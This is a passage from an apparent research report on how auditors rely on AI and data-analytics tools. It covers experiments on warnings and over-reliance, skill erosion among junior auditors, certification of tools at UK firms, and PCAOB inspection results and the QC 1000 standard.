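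The specialist correctly challenged management in every version of the experiment, so auditors who relied more on the advice were more skeptical of the client. That is a benefit, since auditors who discounted the advice were more willing to accept management's rate. But no auditor saw a specialist whose AI had made a mistake, so the results don't establish whether feeling secure makes auditors examine advice more fairly or just makes them more agreeable. Giving half the participants advice with a visible error, such as an interest rate from the wrong country, would distinguish between these explanations.

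The researchers also suggest that firms say "skill building" instead of "upskilling," which can imply that staff lack expertise. The change costs nothing, but the suggestion is an extrapolation, because the experiments varied what auditors wrote about themselves, not what their firms called the training.

Auditors may also avoid analytics because they fear an inspector will question the evidence. Eilifsen, Kinserdal and colleagues studied audits of 2017 accounts in Norway and found that none of the five large firms had made advanced tools mandatory, because their heads of professional practice were unsure how inspectors would treat such evidence. In *Enhancing Auditors' Reliance on Data Analytics under Inspection Risk*, Cao, Duh and colleagues (2022) tested whether auditors' beliefs about ability change their response to this fear. They prompted some Big Four auditors to think that people's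 ability stays the same (a fixed mindset) and others to think that people can develop it (a growth mindset).

Cao and colleagues found that a high risk of inspection made auditors given a fixed-mindset prompt rely less on analytics and those given a growth-mindset prompt rely more. This result is useful because firms cannot remove the risk of inspection but can change how they talk about ability. It is also a little worrying, because the chance of an inspection is not evidence about whether an analysis is right. An auditor who relies more on analytics when inspection is likely is therefore no closer to calibrated reliance than one who relies less.

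The tone of a firm's messages may matter for some staff. Dharmasiri, Phang and colleagues found in *Role of Motive and Persuasive Messages in Auditors' Reliance on Data Analytics* that auditors motivated by enjoyment were more likely to rely on analytics after less forceful messages, especially if they were comfortable with technology. A gentle message is probably better than an order to use the software, but it only promotes the software unless it also explains when the software fails.

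### Getting auditors to catch wrong output

A warning is the easiest remedy for over-reliance to apply. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested several warnings on 175 university students, not auditors. The students classified tissue samples for an invented disease by whether each sample had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each of 60 samples. It was wrong on the 10 samples that had 40% dark cells and 60% light cells.

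Some students read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and a third group read nothing about accuracy. On the ten samples where the AI was wrong, the first group made the same mistake 13% of the time, the second 20% and the third 29%. On the other 50, all three groups were right about 98% or 99% of the time. Compared with no information, the "20% wrong" message cut acceptance of wrong recommendations by 16 points and acceptance of right ones by less than one point, so it helped students tell wrong recommendations from right ones.

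However, the conditions favored the warning because the other samples were so easy that students hardly needed the AI, so a warning was unlikely to make them reject good advice. The same warning could lead an auditor judging a complicated contract to reject sound output. The difference in results between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" could also be due to chance, so the experiment is weak evidence that firms should prefer one wording to the other.

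Knowing the error rate was not enough to keep students from following wrong recommendations. Those who had read nothing about accuracy followed wrong recommendations most often, even though they later estimated that 22% were wrong, closer to the true 17% than either of the other groups. They also followed wrong recommendations more as the task went on, while students who had read the "20% wrong" message stayed cautious.

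The next two experiments used a vaguer message, that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. Among 198 people recruited online, those who saw this warning copied about 17% of the AI's errors, compared with about 30% for those who did not. In a third experiment, with 243 people, participants copied 32% of the errors with the warning and 35% without it, which is not a significant difference. People who had no AI got only 4% of the same samples wrong.

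The warning in the third experiment did seem to help later. After the researchers switched the AI off, people who had received no warning still made the AI's characteristic mistake on 24% of those samples, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never used the AI. An auditor who works for months with a tool that misreads one kind of lease might keep misreading those leases when working without it.

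A warning would probably work better if it specified where the AI goes wrong. Unlike "the tool may make mistakes," a warning that "the tool is unreliable on franchise revenue" helps an auditor decide which contracts to open. A message from a partner may also influence auditors more than one on a screen. In Koreff and Perreault's experiment, auditors showed no bias toward the client after hearing that the partner wanted more skepticism.

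Recording a judgment before seeing the output takes more time, but it is clearer how this would reduce errors. If an auditor is right on 80% of contracts, the tool is right on 90%, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 26 contracts in 100 and both be wrong on 2. An auditor who investigates the 26 disagreements and resolves them correctly will be right on 98 contracts, compared with 90 by always accepting the tool's answer. The benefit shrinks if both tend to make errors on the same contracts. If the auditor is also wrong on 6 of the 10 contracts the tool gets wrong, investigating disagreements can raise the total to at most 94.

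This works only if auditors write down their first judgment before seeing the tool's answer. Otherwise, they may drift toward that answer and hide the disagreement. At ten minutes a contract, 100 first judgments take nearly 17 hours, so a firm would have to reserve them for risky items. The practice could also cause under-reliance, since people can become attached to an opinion once they have written it down.

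Research on auditors offers some indirect support. Rose, Rose and colleagues (2017) varied when 127 senior auditors from two Big Four firms saw visualizations of large data sets. Auditors who saw them before more traditional evidence had difficulty recognizing patterns in them. When the patterns contradicted management, auditors who saw the visualizations after the traditional evidence were more concerned about misstatements and added more hours to the budget. The experiment did not test whether recording a view helps, but it suggests that auditors get more from a tool when they already know something about the account.

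Explanations are a less dependable remedy. Vicente and Matute review studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance and others in which they increased it, and cite a meta-analysis that found no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. Among auditors, fuller explanations mostly changed whom they believed. For example, Commerford and Holman found that a fuller explanation closed the gap in how much auditors believed human and AI specialists. Explanations are most likely to help people tell correct outputs from incorrect ones when they make an output quicker to check.

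Firms can also plant errors in a tool's output and tell auditors afterward which ones they missed. Auditors rarely learn that they accepted a result that wrongly showed no problems, and planted errors would give them that feedback within days. Vicente and Matute cite research in which people who saw an AI fail at the start followed it less, but they note that a bad first impression can also make people too reluctant to use it.

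If a tool makes 10 errors in 500 outputs and the firm plants 10 more, auditors will see about twice as many errors as the tool makes. If they receive feedback only on the planted errors, they will only ever be told that the tool was wrong. To avoid making auditors averse to the tool, the firm should also send feedback on correct outputs they rejected and state the tool's actual error rate.

An error planted in a live audit could end up in the audit file if everybody misses it, so a training copy is safer. Eilifsen and Kinserdal describe a teaching case at the Norwegian School of Economics in which students search artificial data containing seeded misstatements. Instructors can choose how many frauds or anomalies to include, and a firm could plant errors in a tool's scores in the same way. However, auditors will be more alert in an exercise than at a client, so their results would probably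 overstate how well they perform on real audits.

An individual's score will also be imprecise. An auditor who catches 12 of 20 seeded errors could have a true detection rate from about 36% to 81%. Firms should use such scores to compare tools and training methods, and be very cautious about using them in appraisals.

Some researchers hope to make auditors more inquisitive rather than more suspicious. *Thinking Outside of the Box* (Bibler, Carpenter and colleagues, 2023) proposes an innovation mindset for fraud work with data analytics. The mindset is meant to make auditors think more flexibly, so that they consider several explanations for a pattern instead of settling on the first. It may also suit the juniors described in Terry College of Business' *Empowered auditors make for more efficient audits*, who worry about "wasting time" on flags. Their worry is reasonable, since supervisors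 mark down fruitless follow-up.

According to Eilifsen and Kinserdal, the same research team has asked whether an innovation mindset also protects auditors from a conflict of goals. Firms often encourage staff to use analytics to find insights that clients will value, but an auditor looking for the retailer's slowest stores may pay less attention to whether the sales at its best store are real. Tests of the mindset prompt should include honest as well as fraudulent accounts, because a more imaginative auditor could also think of more reasons to investigate a harmless entry.

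### A sequence for a firm

A firm should first measure whether its auditors over-rely or under-rely on each tool, because the right remedy depends on the direction of the error. "Untested" in the table means that none of the studies above tested the step.

| Step | What the firm does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Measure both acceptance rates | Recheck a random sample of accepted and rejected outputs, and add seeded errors on a training copy | Borrowed from general research on people and AI |
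| Publish the tool's weaknesses | State its error rate and name the clients and items on which it fails | Warnings about error rates: borrowed from simulated medical tasks. Naming the weak points: untested |
| Put the auditor's view first | On risky items, hide the output until the auditor has read the evidence and recorded a view, then investigate disagreements | Reading traditional evidence first: tested on auditors. Recording a view: borrowed from general research on people and AI |
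| Give feedback | Tell auditors which seeded errors they accepted and which correct outputs they rejected | Untested |
| Help teams that reject sound output | Explain how colleagues built the test, and use affirmation or growth-mindset exercises | Tested on auditors, but not for discrimination |
| Measure again | Keep the remedies that widen the gap between the two rates | Untested |

The firm should not give affirmation exercises to everyone. A team that already accepts 95% of a tool's output, including most of its mistakes, does not need an exercise that makes it more receptive.

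A firm could test a remedy by assigning it at random to half its teams and comparing them with the rest. This takes more data than a typical experiment provides. To detect a fall from 40% to 30% in the share of wrong outputs that auditors accept, the firm would need about 350 wrong outputs in each half, and more if the same few auditors judged most of them. A large firm could collect that many in one training season by planting errors, but a small firm would probably have to pool results with other firms that use the same software.

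If a remedy raises both acceptance rates equally, the firm can still use it selectively. Encouraging more reliance is reasonable for a tool that checks the arithmetic in the financial statements and is almost always right, but not for one that clears revenue contracts, where one wrong acceptance could hide a material misstatement.

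## Training junior auditors when software does the routine work

Most remedies for over-reliance assume that auditors can recognize a wrong output if they look carefully. Today's managers often can, because they spent years as juniors checking invoices, contracts and bank reconciliations. Juniors who start now may do much less of that work, so firms have to decide how else to teach them this skill.

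### How auditors learn to be skeptical

According to Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022), in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, experts know how the parts of their field fit together and can recognize familiar patterns in new cases. Novices tend to remember surface details instead. Suppose a junior finds that a pump manufacturer recorded a sale in December but delivered the pumps in January. The junior may learn only to check delivery dates at pump manufacturers. A more experienced auditor would remember that managers chasing a sales target may record revenue early, and look for this at a software company too.

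People can pick up such patterns just by doing the work, but this gets harder as the work becomes more complex. The table lists the main kinds of practice junior auditors get and how automation may change them.

| Practice | What a junior can learn from it | When a tool does the routine work |
|---|---|---|
| Reading ordinary documents | What is normal for this kind of client | Mostly disappears, because the junior opens only the exceptions |
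| Finding errors | How a mistake or fraud appears in the records | The junior investigates flagged errors but rarely has to notice one unprompted |
| Answering review notes | What evidence a senior colleague would have wanted | Continues, but the notes may concern work the tool did |
| Talking to the client's staff | When an explanation is vague or doesn't fit the records | Continues, but the junior may know the records less well |

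An auditor who has seen hundreds of genuine delivery notes has a better chance of noticing an odd one. Junior auditors lose this practice when software reads the documents for them, and the loss is easy to overlook because reading ordinary documents seems a poor use of time. Seethamraju and Hecimovic cite research by Samiolo and colleagues, who found that automating low-value tasks removes deliberation and sense-making that early-career auditors need. Samiolo and colleagues also found that auditors' ability to use AI on higher-value tasks depends on their experience of the low-value ones.

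### The theory of technology dominance

Arnold and Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance in 1998 to explain why large professional firms had almost entirely abandoned expert systems that they had championed a decade earlier. The theory covers when people rely on a decision aid, how this affects their decisions, and what happens to their skills over time.

In this theory, reliance means taking the aid's process and output into account when making one's own decision, so it is a matter of degree. Beginners rely on an aid heavily, then less as they gain some experience. More experienced people rely on it more when the task is complex, when they know the aid well, and when its process seems to match how an expert would reason.

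Whether relying on a tool helps depends on the user's expertise. A novice using an expert's tool may enter the wrong information and then be unable to tell that the answer is unreasonable. For example, a loan-loss tool might require the user to say whether a borrower is in financial difficulty. A junior who doesn't know that a renegotiated payment schedule can be a warning sign may answer "no" and accept the low estimate that results. An expert is more likely to question the estimate and can treat the tool as an "electronic colleague," in Arnold and Sutton's phrase. Sutton and colleagues cite a study of insolvency professionals in which a system made novices' decisions more biased but helped experts reduce their usual biases.

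The theory predicts that, over time, experienced people lose skills they no longer practice and novices never acquire them. According to its 2022 extension, novices fail to learn because they focus on completing the system's steps, remember where to find an answer instead of the answer itself, and overestimate what they know. At one large audit firm, junior auditors thought they were better than their predecessors because the system made tasks so easy. Their more experienced colleagues doubted that the juniors could do the work without it.

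A firm could test the prediction about novices by randomly assigning half its recruits to use the tool from the first day and the other half to work by hand for a year. Two years later, it could test everyone without the tool and with a version containing planted errors. If the early tool users did as well as the others on both tests, that would be strong evidence against the theory. If they did worse only without the tool, the firm might reasonably consider the difference unimportant.

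Other parts of the theory are harder to refute. If novices made good decisions with an expert's tool, a defender could say that the tool must have matched their expertise. To rule this out, researchers would need to measure the novices' expertise and the level the tool suits beforehand. The extended theory also accepts that a tool can teach its users if it shows them how experts organize a problem, so evidence that some juniors learn well from software would not count against it, only against a blanket claim that aids erode skill.

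### Evidence on long-term use

In *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008) studied auditors from three major international firms whose software gave different amounts of guidance. Without using their firm's system, the auditors had to list the main business risks common to clients in an industry they knew. Those who normally used a system with little decision support listed more relevant risks.

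The auditors in Arnold, Collier and colleagues' *Can Knowledge-Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?* (2018) averaged about six years' experience, so they had had plenty of time to gain or lose skills. But the study covered only three firms, and differences in their recruitment, training or clients could also explain the result. Listing risks from memory is also only part of an auditor's job, and auditors whose software always supplies a list have little reason to memorize one.

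A similar comparison by Stuart and Prawitt, which Arnold and colleagues also describe, makes recruitment a less likely explanation. Auditors from a firm with a highly formalized process did as well as those from a less formalized firm on two simple tasks, but significantly worse on two complex ones. If the formalized firm had hired weaker auditors, they might have done worse on all four tasks, although the simple ones may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

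Sutton and colleagues describe an experiment by McCall and co-authors in which one group of management accountants learned with a computerized knowledge system and another searched printed materials. The group with the system did better on projects during the course. Several weeks later, when neither group had any materials, the group that had used the system remembered less and performed worse. A firm that judged the system by the quality of work during the course would have missed these later results.

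*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of skill loss, based on 25 interviews about an accounting-services company in Northern Europe. From 2008, the company's accountants used software that calculated the depreciation of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, and produced finished tax reports. The software rarely made mistakes, so the accountants gradually stopped checking its reports and following changes in tax law. When the director later asked where some numbers in a tax report came from, an accountant replied that they came from the software's report.

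In 2015 the company replaced the software to simplify its IT systems. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about mismatches in the accounts. Nobody had allocated certain depreciation differences, because the old software had done it automatically and the accountants hadn't realized it needed doing. The company had to call in the software vendor's consultants to correct the reports.

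One of the accountants, Sue (a pseudonym), had extensive experience with fixed assets before the software arrived, but still struggled without it. Two others, Amy and Mary, joined at about the time it arrived and never learned the details of fixed-asset accounting. The case therefore seems to show that some accountants lost skills while others never developed them. The damage was at least partly reversible. The accountants did the calculations in spreadsheets, studied the rules and attended mandatory training, and their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017.

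The study covers one company, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues reconstructed the loss of skill from interviews, without measuring anyone's skills beforehand. The software also followed fixed rules, unlike a language model. For seven years the loss of skill caused no visible problems, because the software worked. In an audit firm, it might cause problems even while the tool is still in use, because staff need their skills to notice when the tool is wrong about a particular client.

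### What firms and audit committees expect

The people Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed had not yet seen AI cause a loss of competence. They expected to limit any such loss partly by using AI only for narrow tasks and keeping its use optional. One partner thought the skills needed for "repetitive mundane tasks" could become obsolete without harm, but worried that auditors would lose experience if firms used AI for work that involved a lot of judgment.

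These interviews are weak evidence that juniors are learning enough. Of the 14 people interviewed, seven were partners and only four were auditors or audit managers. Sutton and colleagues report that when Stensjö interviewed junior auditors about the analytic tools in their firms' systems, the juniors admitted they didn't really know what they were doing. The firms' safeguards are also changing. EY plans to have AI agents support every audit activity by 2028, which goes well beyond narrow, optional tools. And some firms were counting on auditors to review a tool's work using skills they had gained by doing the same work manually, but the next group of reviewers may not have those skills.

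The PCAOB's *2024 Conversations With Audit Committee Chairs* (2025) summarizes interviews with 272 chairs of audit committees, the board committees that choose and oversee a company's auditor. A key concern was how new auditors would develop the skills to challenge AI responses. The interviews show that clients are worried, but the chairs see little of how junior auditors learn.

### The case for less routine work

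Routine checking can be a slow way to learn about errors. If a junior checks 1,500 invoices a year and one in 500 is wrong, the junior will see about three errors. If a tool tests the invoices instead and the junior investigates 230 exceptions, of which one in 23 is a misstatement, the junior will see about ten. The junior will also have more time to ask why each one happened, but will get less practice at spotting unflagged errors.

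Juniors might also take on harder judgments sooner. Arnold and colleagues tried this with 67 insolvency professionals in Australia, most of whom had one to three years' experience. Over three days, the novices decided what should happen to failing companies, a decision normally made by people with at least five years' experience. They worked through real cases with original documents and re-enacted client interviews. At each stage they made a recommendation, consulted an expert system, explained their final decision and then learned what the engagement manager had decided and why.

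The researchers also varied the system. Some novices saw 25 pieces of information arranged the way experts relate them, while others saw them listed alphabetically. Some automatically received explanations that became more advanced during the course, while others had to look them up. Before and after the training, the researchers measured how closely each novice's arrangement of the same information matched the experts', on a scale from 0 to 1.

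| Version of the system | Score after training | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical list, explanations on request | 0.197 | −0.015 |
| Alphabetical list, automatic explanations | 0.248 | +0.018 |
| Expert layout, explanations on request | 0.272 | +0.024 |
| Expert layout, automatic explanations | 0.274 | +0.036 |

The expert layout had a statistically significant effect, but the evidence for automatic explanations was weaker (p = 0.10). All the gains were small. The researchers treat 0.3 as the threshold for strong agreement, and the experts' agreement with one another was 0.588. Firms chose which session their staff attended, so the groups may have differed from the start. About half of the final gap between the alphabetical list and the expert layout, both with explanations on request, existed before training.

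The novices who got the plainest version also had harder cases, prompt feedback and an expert system, yet their understanding moved no closer to the experts'. Many participants nevertheless said they had learned a lot. They may have learned things the test didn't measure, such as how to question a supplier. But a firm can't assume that juniors who get difficult work and enjoy it are becoming experts.

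### Four ways to train juniors

A firm could have juniors work by hand before they get the tool. McCall's experiment supports this indirectly, since people who searched for answers themselves remembered more. The firm would have to accept slower and perhaps worse work at first, but it may not need to withhold software completely. Sutton and colleagues describe a study by Seow in which novices missed more internal control weaknesses when a system made them answer questions about each control than when it gave them a similar list and let them write down strengths and weaknesses themselves.

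Skills from early manual practice can fade, as Sue's did, so firms could also schedule some unaided work every year. The accounting company's recovery suggests that such work can restore skills, but it happened alongside training and self-study, so how much unaided work is enough remains unclear. If a tool cuts the time for testing each of ten accounts from 20 hours to 5, doing one account by hand would raise the total from 50 hours to 65, still below the original 200. If the junior does the manual test before seeing the tool's result, the firm also learns what the junior can do alone.

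Simulated frauds can give junior auditors experience that real audits rarely provide, since some auditors have never detected a material misstatement. One insolvency training program shows that firms can re-enact complicated cases in a few days, but it involved no fraud and produced only small gains. Simulations should therefore include time to compare juniors' reasoning with an expert's. They should also include honest companies, because juniors who find fraud in every exercise will learn to expect it.

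Juniors could also **review AI drafts that contain deliberate errors**. This is the closest of the four to the work they will probably do, but the evidence for it is indirect. Juniors might absorb errors from a draft, as people did from a faulty AI in Vicente and Matute's experiments, so they need quick feedback on what they missed. Some drafts should contain no errors.

Reviewing flawed drafts probably works best after some manual practice. A junior who has never read a lease can notice that two figures in a memo disagree, but is unlikely to notice that the memo omits an option to extend the lease. Asking the junior to list what the memo should cover before reading it would show whether they know enough to review it.

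All four designs take time that clients may not want to pay for. Many of the chairs in the PCAOB's 2024 interviews also wanted to know how automation would reduce audit fees. The PCAOB's *2025 Conversations With Audit Committee Chairs* (2026) again reports questions about AI's effect on fees, but doesn't mention the worry about new auditors' skills. A firm that passes on all the savings from automation to clients will have little left to spend on unaided practice, and clients may not notice the effect on juniors' skills until those juniors become managers.

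## Inspecting audits that used automated tools

Workpapers are confidential, so investors cannot see whether an auditor questioned a tool's output or just accepted it. Inspectors can read the workpapers after the audit, but they judge whether the auditor had enough good evidence, which is related to but different from whether the auditor's reliance on the tool was calibrated.

### What an inspector can and cannot see

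PCAOB inspectors select completed audits, some at random and others because of their risk, and focus on the more complex or risky areas of each. According to the PCAOB's description of its 2026 procedures, they read the workpapers for those areas and interview the audit team. If they still suspect a deficiency after discussing it with the firm, they describe it in a written comment form, to which the firm can respond. Part I.A of the public inspection report lists the most serious cases, in which the firm did not have sufficient appropriate evidence when it issued its opinion.

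Inspectors see only the records the auditor kept and what the company has published. They have no direct access to the company's management or books, so they often cannot tell whether a deficient audit missed a misstatement. If a tool found no exceptions, an inspector can ask whether the team had good reason to believe that result, but usually cannot check whether it was right.

Suppose a medical supplies wholesaler issued 240,000 sales invoices, and the audit team used a tool to match each one with an order and a delivery record. An inspector might compare two possible files for this audit as follows.

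| What the inspector checks | File that passes | File that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Data completeness | The team compared the invoice total with the ledger, found that a subsidiary was missing and tested its sales separately | The team notes only that the client's IT staff supplied "all invoices" |
| Suitability | The team left out service contracts, which have no delivery record | The team cites the firm's approval of the tool and nothing else |
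| Settings | Delivery within 3 days of the invoice, because the wholesaler ships from stock, with year-end deliveries tested by hand | Delivery within 30 days, with no reason given |
| Follow-up | 310 exceptions, grouped by cause, with shipping documents to support each explanation | 12 exceptions, all "timing differences per sales manager" |
| Documentation | The tool's version, and the settings and results of each run | The results of the last run |
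| Review | The manager questioned one group of exceptions and asked for more documents | The manager signed off without comment |

The 30-day setting is the worst problem in the second file. The tool would match an invoice dated December 10 with a delivery on January 5, so it could not catch revenue recorded a few weeks too early. An inspector might discover this by asking the senior why the team chose 30 days. If the senior says 30 was the default, nobody judged whether it was appropriate. The wholesaler's revenue may still be correct, but the auditor did not have the evidence to conclude that it was.

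The first file passes, but this doesn't show that the auditors who prepared it generally rely on tools well. An auditor who accepts everything can look careful if the tool happens to be right and the firm's template includes the right questions, while a thoughtful auditor who wrote very little down might fail.

### Certification at six UK firms

The FRC has looked at how firms check their tools before auditors use them. In its 2020 review of audit technology, it said that building tools into a firm's audit methodology is crucial to the tools' success, because this helps teams understand when a tool suits a client and what further work they need to do. It also listed certification as a subject for later work.

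That work became the FRC's *Thematic Review* (June 2025), which covered BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC. All six firms had processes for certifying automated tools before releasing them, and all tested whether a tool worked as intended, for instance by comparing its output with the expected output. Some had no formal written policy for certification.

Only two firms' certification templates explicitly stated a tool's limitations. The other firms said they told users about limitations through training and guidance where relevant. But firms typically offered formal training only for global tools that they expected many audit teams to use. If a less common tool cannot handle service contracts, a team may learn this only by reading the guidance closely.

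The FRC also found that some older tools had never been formally certified, and that some firms exempted tools that only a few teams used. Firms typically recertified a tool only when it changed, and generally relied on the person responsible for it to notice when a change required a new check. One firm required recertification at least every three years, which the FRC welcomed.

A central group certifies tools that many teams use and keeps the evidence. An inspector therefore has to look outside the audit file to find out how well the firm tested the tool. The audit team is still responsible for checking that the client's data are complete, although some central templates did not explicitly say so.

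No firm formally measured how its tools affected audit quality. Firms mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically for licensing, and one reported usage against targets. Usage targets are a poor measure of quality because a team can meet them by running a tool where it doesn't fit or by ignoring its output.

These findings are already old, because the firms answered the FRC's questions in the second quarter of 2024, when their generative AI was limited to applications such as chatbots that helped staff work faster. The firms were still planning how to change certification for tools that include AI. Since then, some of them have released agents that carry out audit procedures. The FRC examined policies and a small sample of tools, so it did not measure how often audit teams misused the tools.

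### Findings and warnings

Much of what regulators have said about over-reliance, including George Botic's remarks in 2025, warns about what might happen. The FRC's certification review does report observed gaps, but these were in firms' processes.

Inspectors have found deficiencies in how auditors test data that are directly relevant to automated tools. In the PCAOB's 2025 inspections, the most common serious deficiencies at both BDO USA and Grant Thornton were in testing estimates and the data or reports used in substantive procedures, which look for misstatements in the accounts themselves (Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). The IAASB's catalog describes a similar problem with input data.

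Auditors could make this mistake with a simple spreadsheet, and Ho and Flook do not connect it to AI. But software can make it more serious. An auditor who traces sixty invoices from an incomplete report to delivery notes at least has independent evidence about those sixty. If a tool instead matches 240,000 invoices with delivery records from the same unreliable system, the larger test may provide very little extra assurance.

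### When less effort looks like lower quality

Reviewers can also be too hard on sound work. *Auditing with data and analytics* (Emett, Kaplan and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments that tested this with experienced external reviewers. Half judged a hypothetical audit that used data analytics, and the other half judged one that provided the same level of assurance through traditional procedures.

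In the first experiment, reviewers rated the analytics approach as lower in quality because they thought it took less effort. Psychologists call this the effort heuristic. The reviewers judged the procedure's quality, its ability to detect misstatements and its effect on legal risk. They averaged 17 years of audit experience, according to *Perceptions about analytics-aided audit quality* (2020), a Journal of Accountancy interview with the researchers.

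In the second experiment, reviewers first read one of two speeches. Those who read the speech stressing the importance of effort again rated the analytics approach lower. In the other speech, a respected member of the profession argued that quality depends on how well auditors carry out their work and that more effort doesn't necessarily improve it. Reviewers who read this speech rated the two approaches similarly, even though it never mentioned analytics.

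Reviewers have some reason to consider effort. Kaplan acknowledged in the interview that it generally matters and leads to good outcomes. A reviewer who does not know a tool's detection rate may have little other evidence, so a firm could help by providing test results for the tool. The researchers also considered asking reviewers to count the firm's work in building the tool as part of the audit's effort, but did not test this.

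Neither experiment included an audit in which the team had used analytics badly, so the speech about execution might have made reviewers fairer or more lenient toward any audit that took little effort. The participants were partners and managers who had done peer reviews or internal quality reviews, not PCAOB inspectors, who can interview the team before reaching a conclusion.

Fear of such judgments can discourage firms from using good tools, as it did at the large firms in Norway. Emett advised that, for now, firms using analytics have to do a better audit than before, not just the same quality of audit more cheaply, or expect some resistance from reviewers. A cautious team might run the tool on every invoice and then test sixty by hand anyway, because inspectors are used to seeing a sample. If the tool's evidence was already good enough, those hours would be better spent on the exceptions.

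Expecting an inspection can also encourage auditors to produce paperwork that protects them without improving the audit. A speaker in the PCAOB's *Audit Regulations 2025 & Beyond* complained that the regulator's own programs take a "check-the-box" approach to compliance and can miss the bigger picture. That seems partly unfair, since an auditor who never checked whether the data was complete has skipped an important step, but a checked box on a form can show only that someone filled it in.

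Generative AI makes the problem of defensive paperwork worse, because an auditor who never thought about the 30-day setting can have a language model write a convincing reason for it in seconds. Inspectors should therefore give less weight to a well-written rationale than they once did. They could ask the senior to explain the setting without looking at the file, or compare the date of the rationale with the date the team ran the tool.

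Clearer rules might reduce the fear. Another speech, the PCAOB's *AI and the Pursuit of Audit Quality*, recommends guidance on using AI responsibly and a standard structure for audit documentation, which would make inspections more efficient. But software could also fill in a standard structure more easily, so inspectors would still need to question the people who did the work.

### Did audits improve, or did inspections weaken?

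In August 2026 the PCAOB published the results of its 2025 inspections of the six largest US firms. The table, which uses Ho and Flook's figures, gives the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO USA | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

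EY's deficiency rate fell from 28% to 5%, or from about 18 audits in 64 to 3. The firm called this the "direct result" of investing $1 billion in technology and talent. *AI: Building Better Independent Auditors?* (Jenkins, 2026) quotes EY as crediting expanded use of AI and advanced analytics, continuous learning, and a shift of staff time toward work that needs judgment. EY had also standardized its audits, dropped unnecessary steps and invested in pay. Even if EY is right about the cause, its explanation does not show how much of the improvement came from AI.

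A timeline in PCAOB staff slides shows that the 2025 inspections covered audits of 2024 accounts, so the results cannot reflect the generative and agentic AI tools that EY introduced in 2026.

George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's Office of General Counsel, doubts that audits improved this much. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that EY's improvement would occur by chance about once in 6,000 times. The Big Four's combined rate fell from 20% to 8%, while he estimates that the earlier trend would have brought it to 14% or 17%. He notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff.

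Kramer also finds the dates of the reports odd. In 2025 the Big Four reports all had the same date. In 2026 Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22. He suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board or, less likely, the SEC to remove findings that the staff had proposed. He admits that this is speculation about a confidential process.

Kramer has good grounds for ruling out chance, but that doesn't favor either technology or lax inspectors as the explanation. His trend is a weak benchmark because it uses at most three years of data. Reports published in March 2025, before the SEC replaced most of the board, already showed a fall from 26% to 20%. NACD's *A Candid Conversation with a PCAOB Board Member* offers a third explanation, that findings fell from their highs after the pandemic as firms rebuilt in-person collaboration and training.

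The results at BDO and Grant Thornton don't settle the question either. Their deficiency rates also fell sharply, which could mean that inspectors had become more lenient with everyone or that the whole profession had recovered from the pandemic. Inspectors still found deficiencies in about a third of the audits they inspected at both firms, but Kramer suspects that regulators favored the largest firms, which would be consistent with high rates elsewhere.

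The draft reports would be the most useful evidence of whether audits improved or the PCAOB became more lenient. Its inspections usually run from April to August, and the new chair did not take office until February 2026. If the new leadership weakened the results, it probably did so after inspectors had reviewed most of the audits. Suppose EY's draft listed 15 deficient audits and the final report listed 3. Most of the improvement would then have come from the regulator removing findings, although some of those findings might have been wrong. If the draft also listed 3, either the audits were better or the inspectors had already become more lenient.

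The public cannot see the drafts, but Kramer points out that firms may discuss them with their clients' audit committees. He suggests that committees ask what changed between the draft and the final report and why, and Congress could ask the same.

Independent inspectors could test for leniency by regrading the same EY audits, 64 from each year, without knowing the published results. If the true gap is as large as the published one, this test would have about a 95% chance of detecting it. If they found similar rates in both years, the published improvement would mostly reflect a change in how the PCAOB graded audits. They should also compare the randomly selected audits separately, in case the PCAOB chose easier audits in 2025.

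EY would need different evidence to show that technology caused the improvement. It could compare audits that used a new tool with similar audits from the same year that did not. If deficiencies fell equally in both groups, better training or staffing would be a more likely cause. Three deficient audits are far too few for this comparison, so the firm would need its own internal inspections, which could cover many more audits.

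Even proof that a tool reduces deficiencies would not show whether auditors rely on it appropriately. It could do so by reminding teams to document their settings, while auditors accepted its wrong answers as often as before.

### QC 1000 and inspections of whole firms

The PCAOB now wants to focus more on how firms control quality across all their audits. Its new standard, QC 1000, requires firms to identify risks to the quality of their work and design responses to them. The PCAOB postponed the standard's effective date from December 15, 2025 to December 15, 2026 because some firms were struggling to prepare. The SEC approved amendments to the standard on November 2, 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*), but the effective date did not change again (Prickett, 2026, *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality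 regulation comes into force*).

QC 1000 requires firms to have policies and procedures that give their technology the necessary capacity, integrity, resiliency, availability, reliability and security. The PCAOB staff's *QC 1000 Questions and Answers* (2026) explains that firms do not need a separate response for each quality and each tool, and can group similar tools together. It adds that integrity and reliability may matter more than the other qualities for analytics platforms and AI tools, because auditors will use the output to make decisions. These answers are the staff's views and are not binding rules.

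For the wholesaler's matching tool, a firm might test each new version on invoices with planted errors and restrict who can change the default settings. But auditors can still use a reliable tool poorly. Under QC 1000, firms are also expected to train people for their roles, and a firm that took this seriously could measure how often its auditors accept the tool's mistakes. The staff does not ask for that measurement in its answers on technology.

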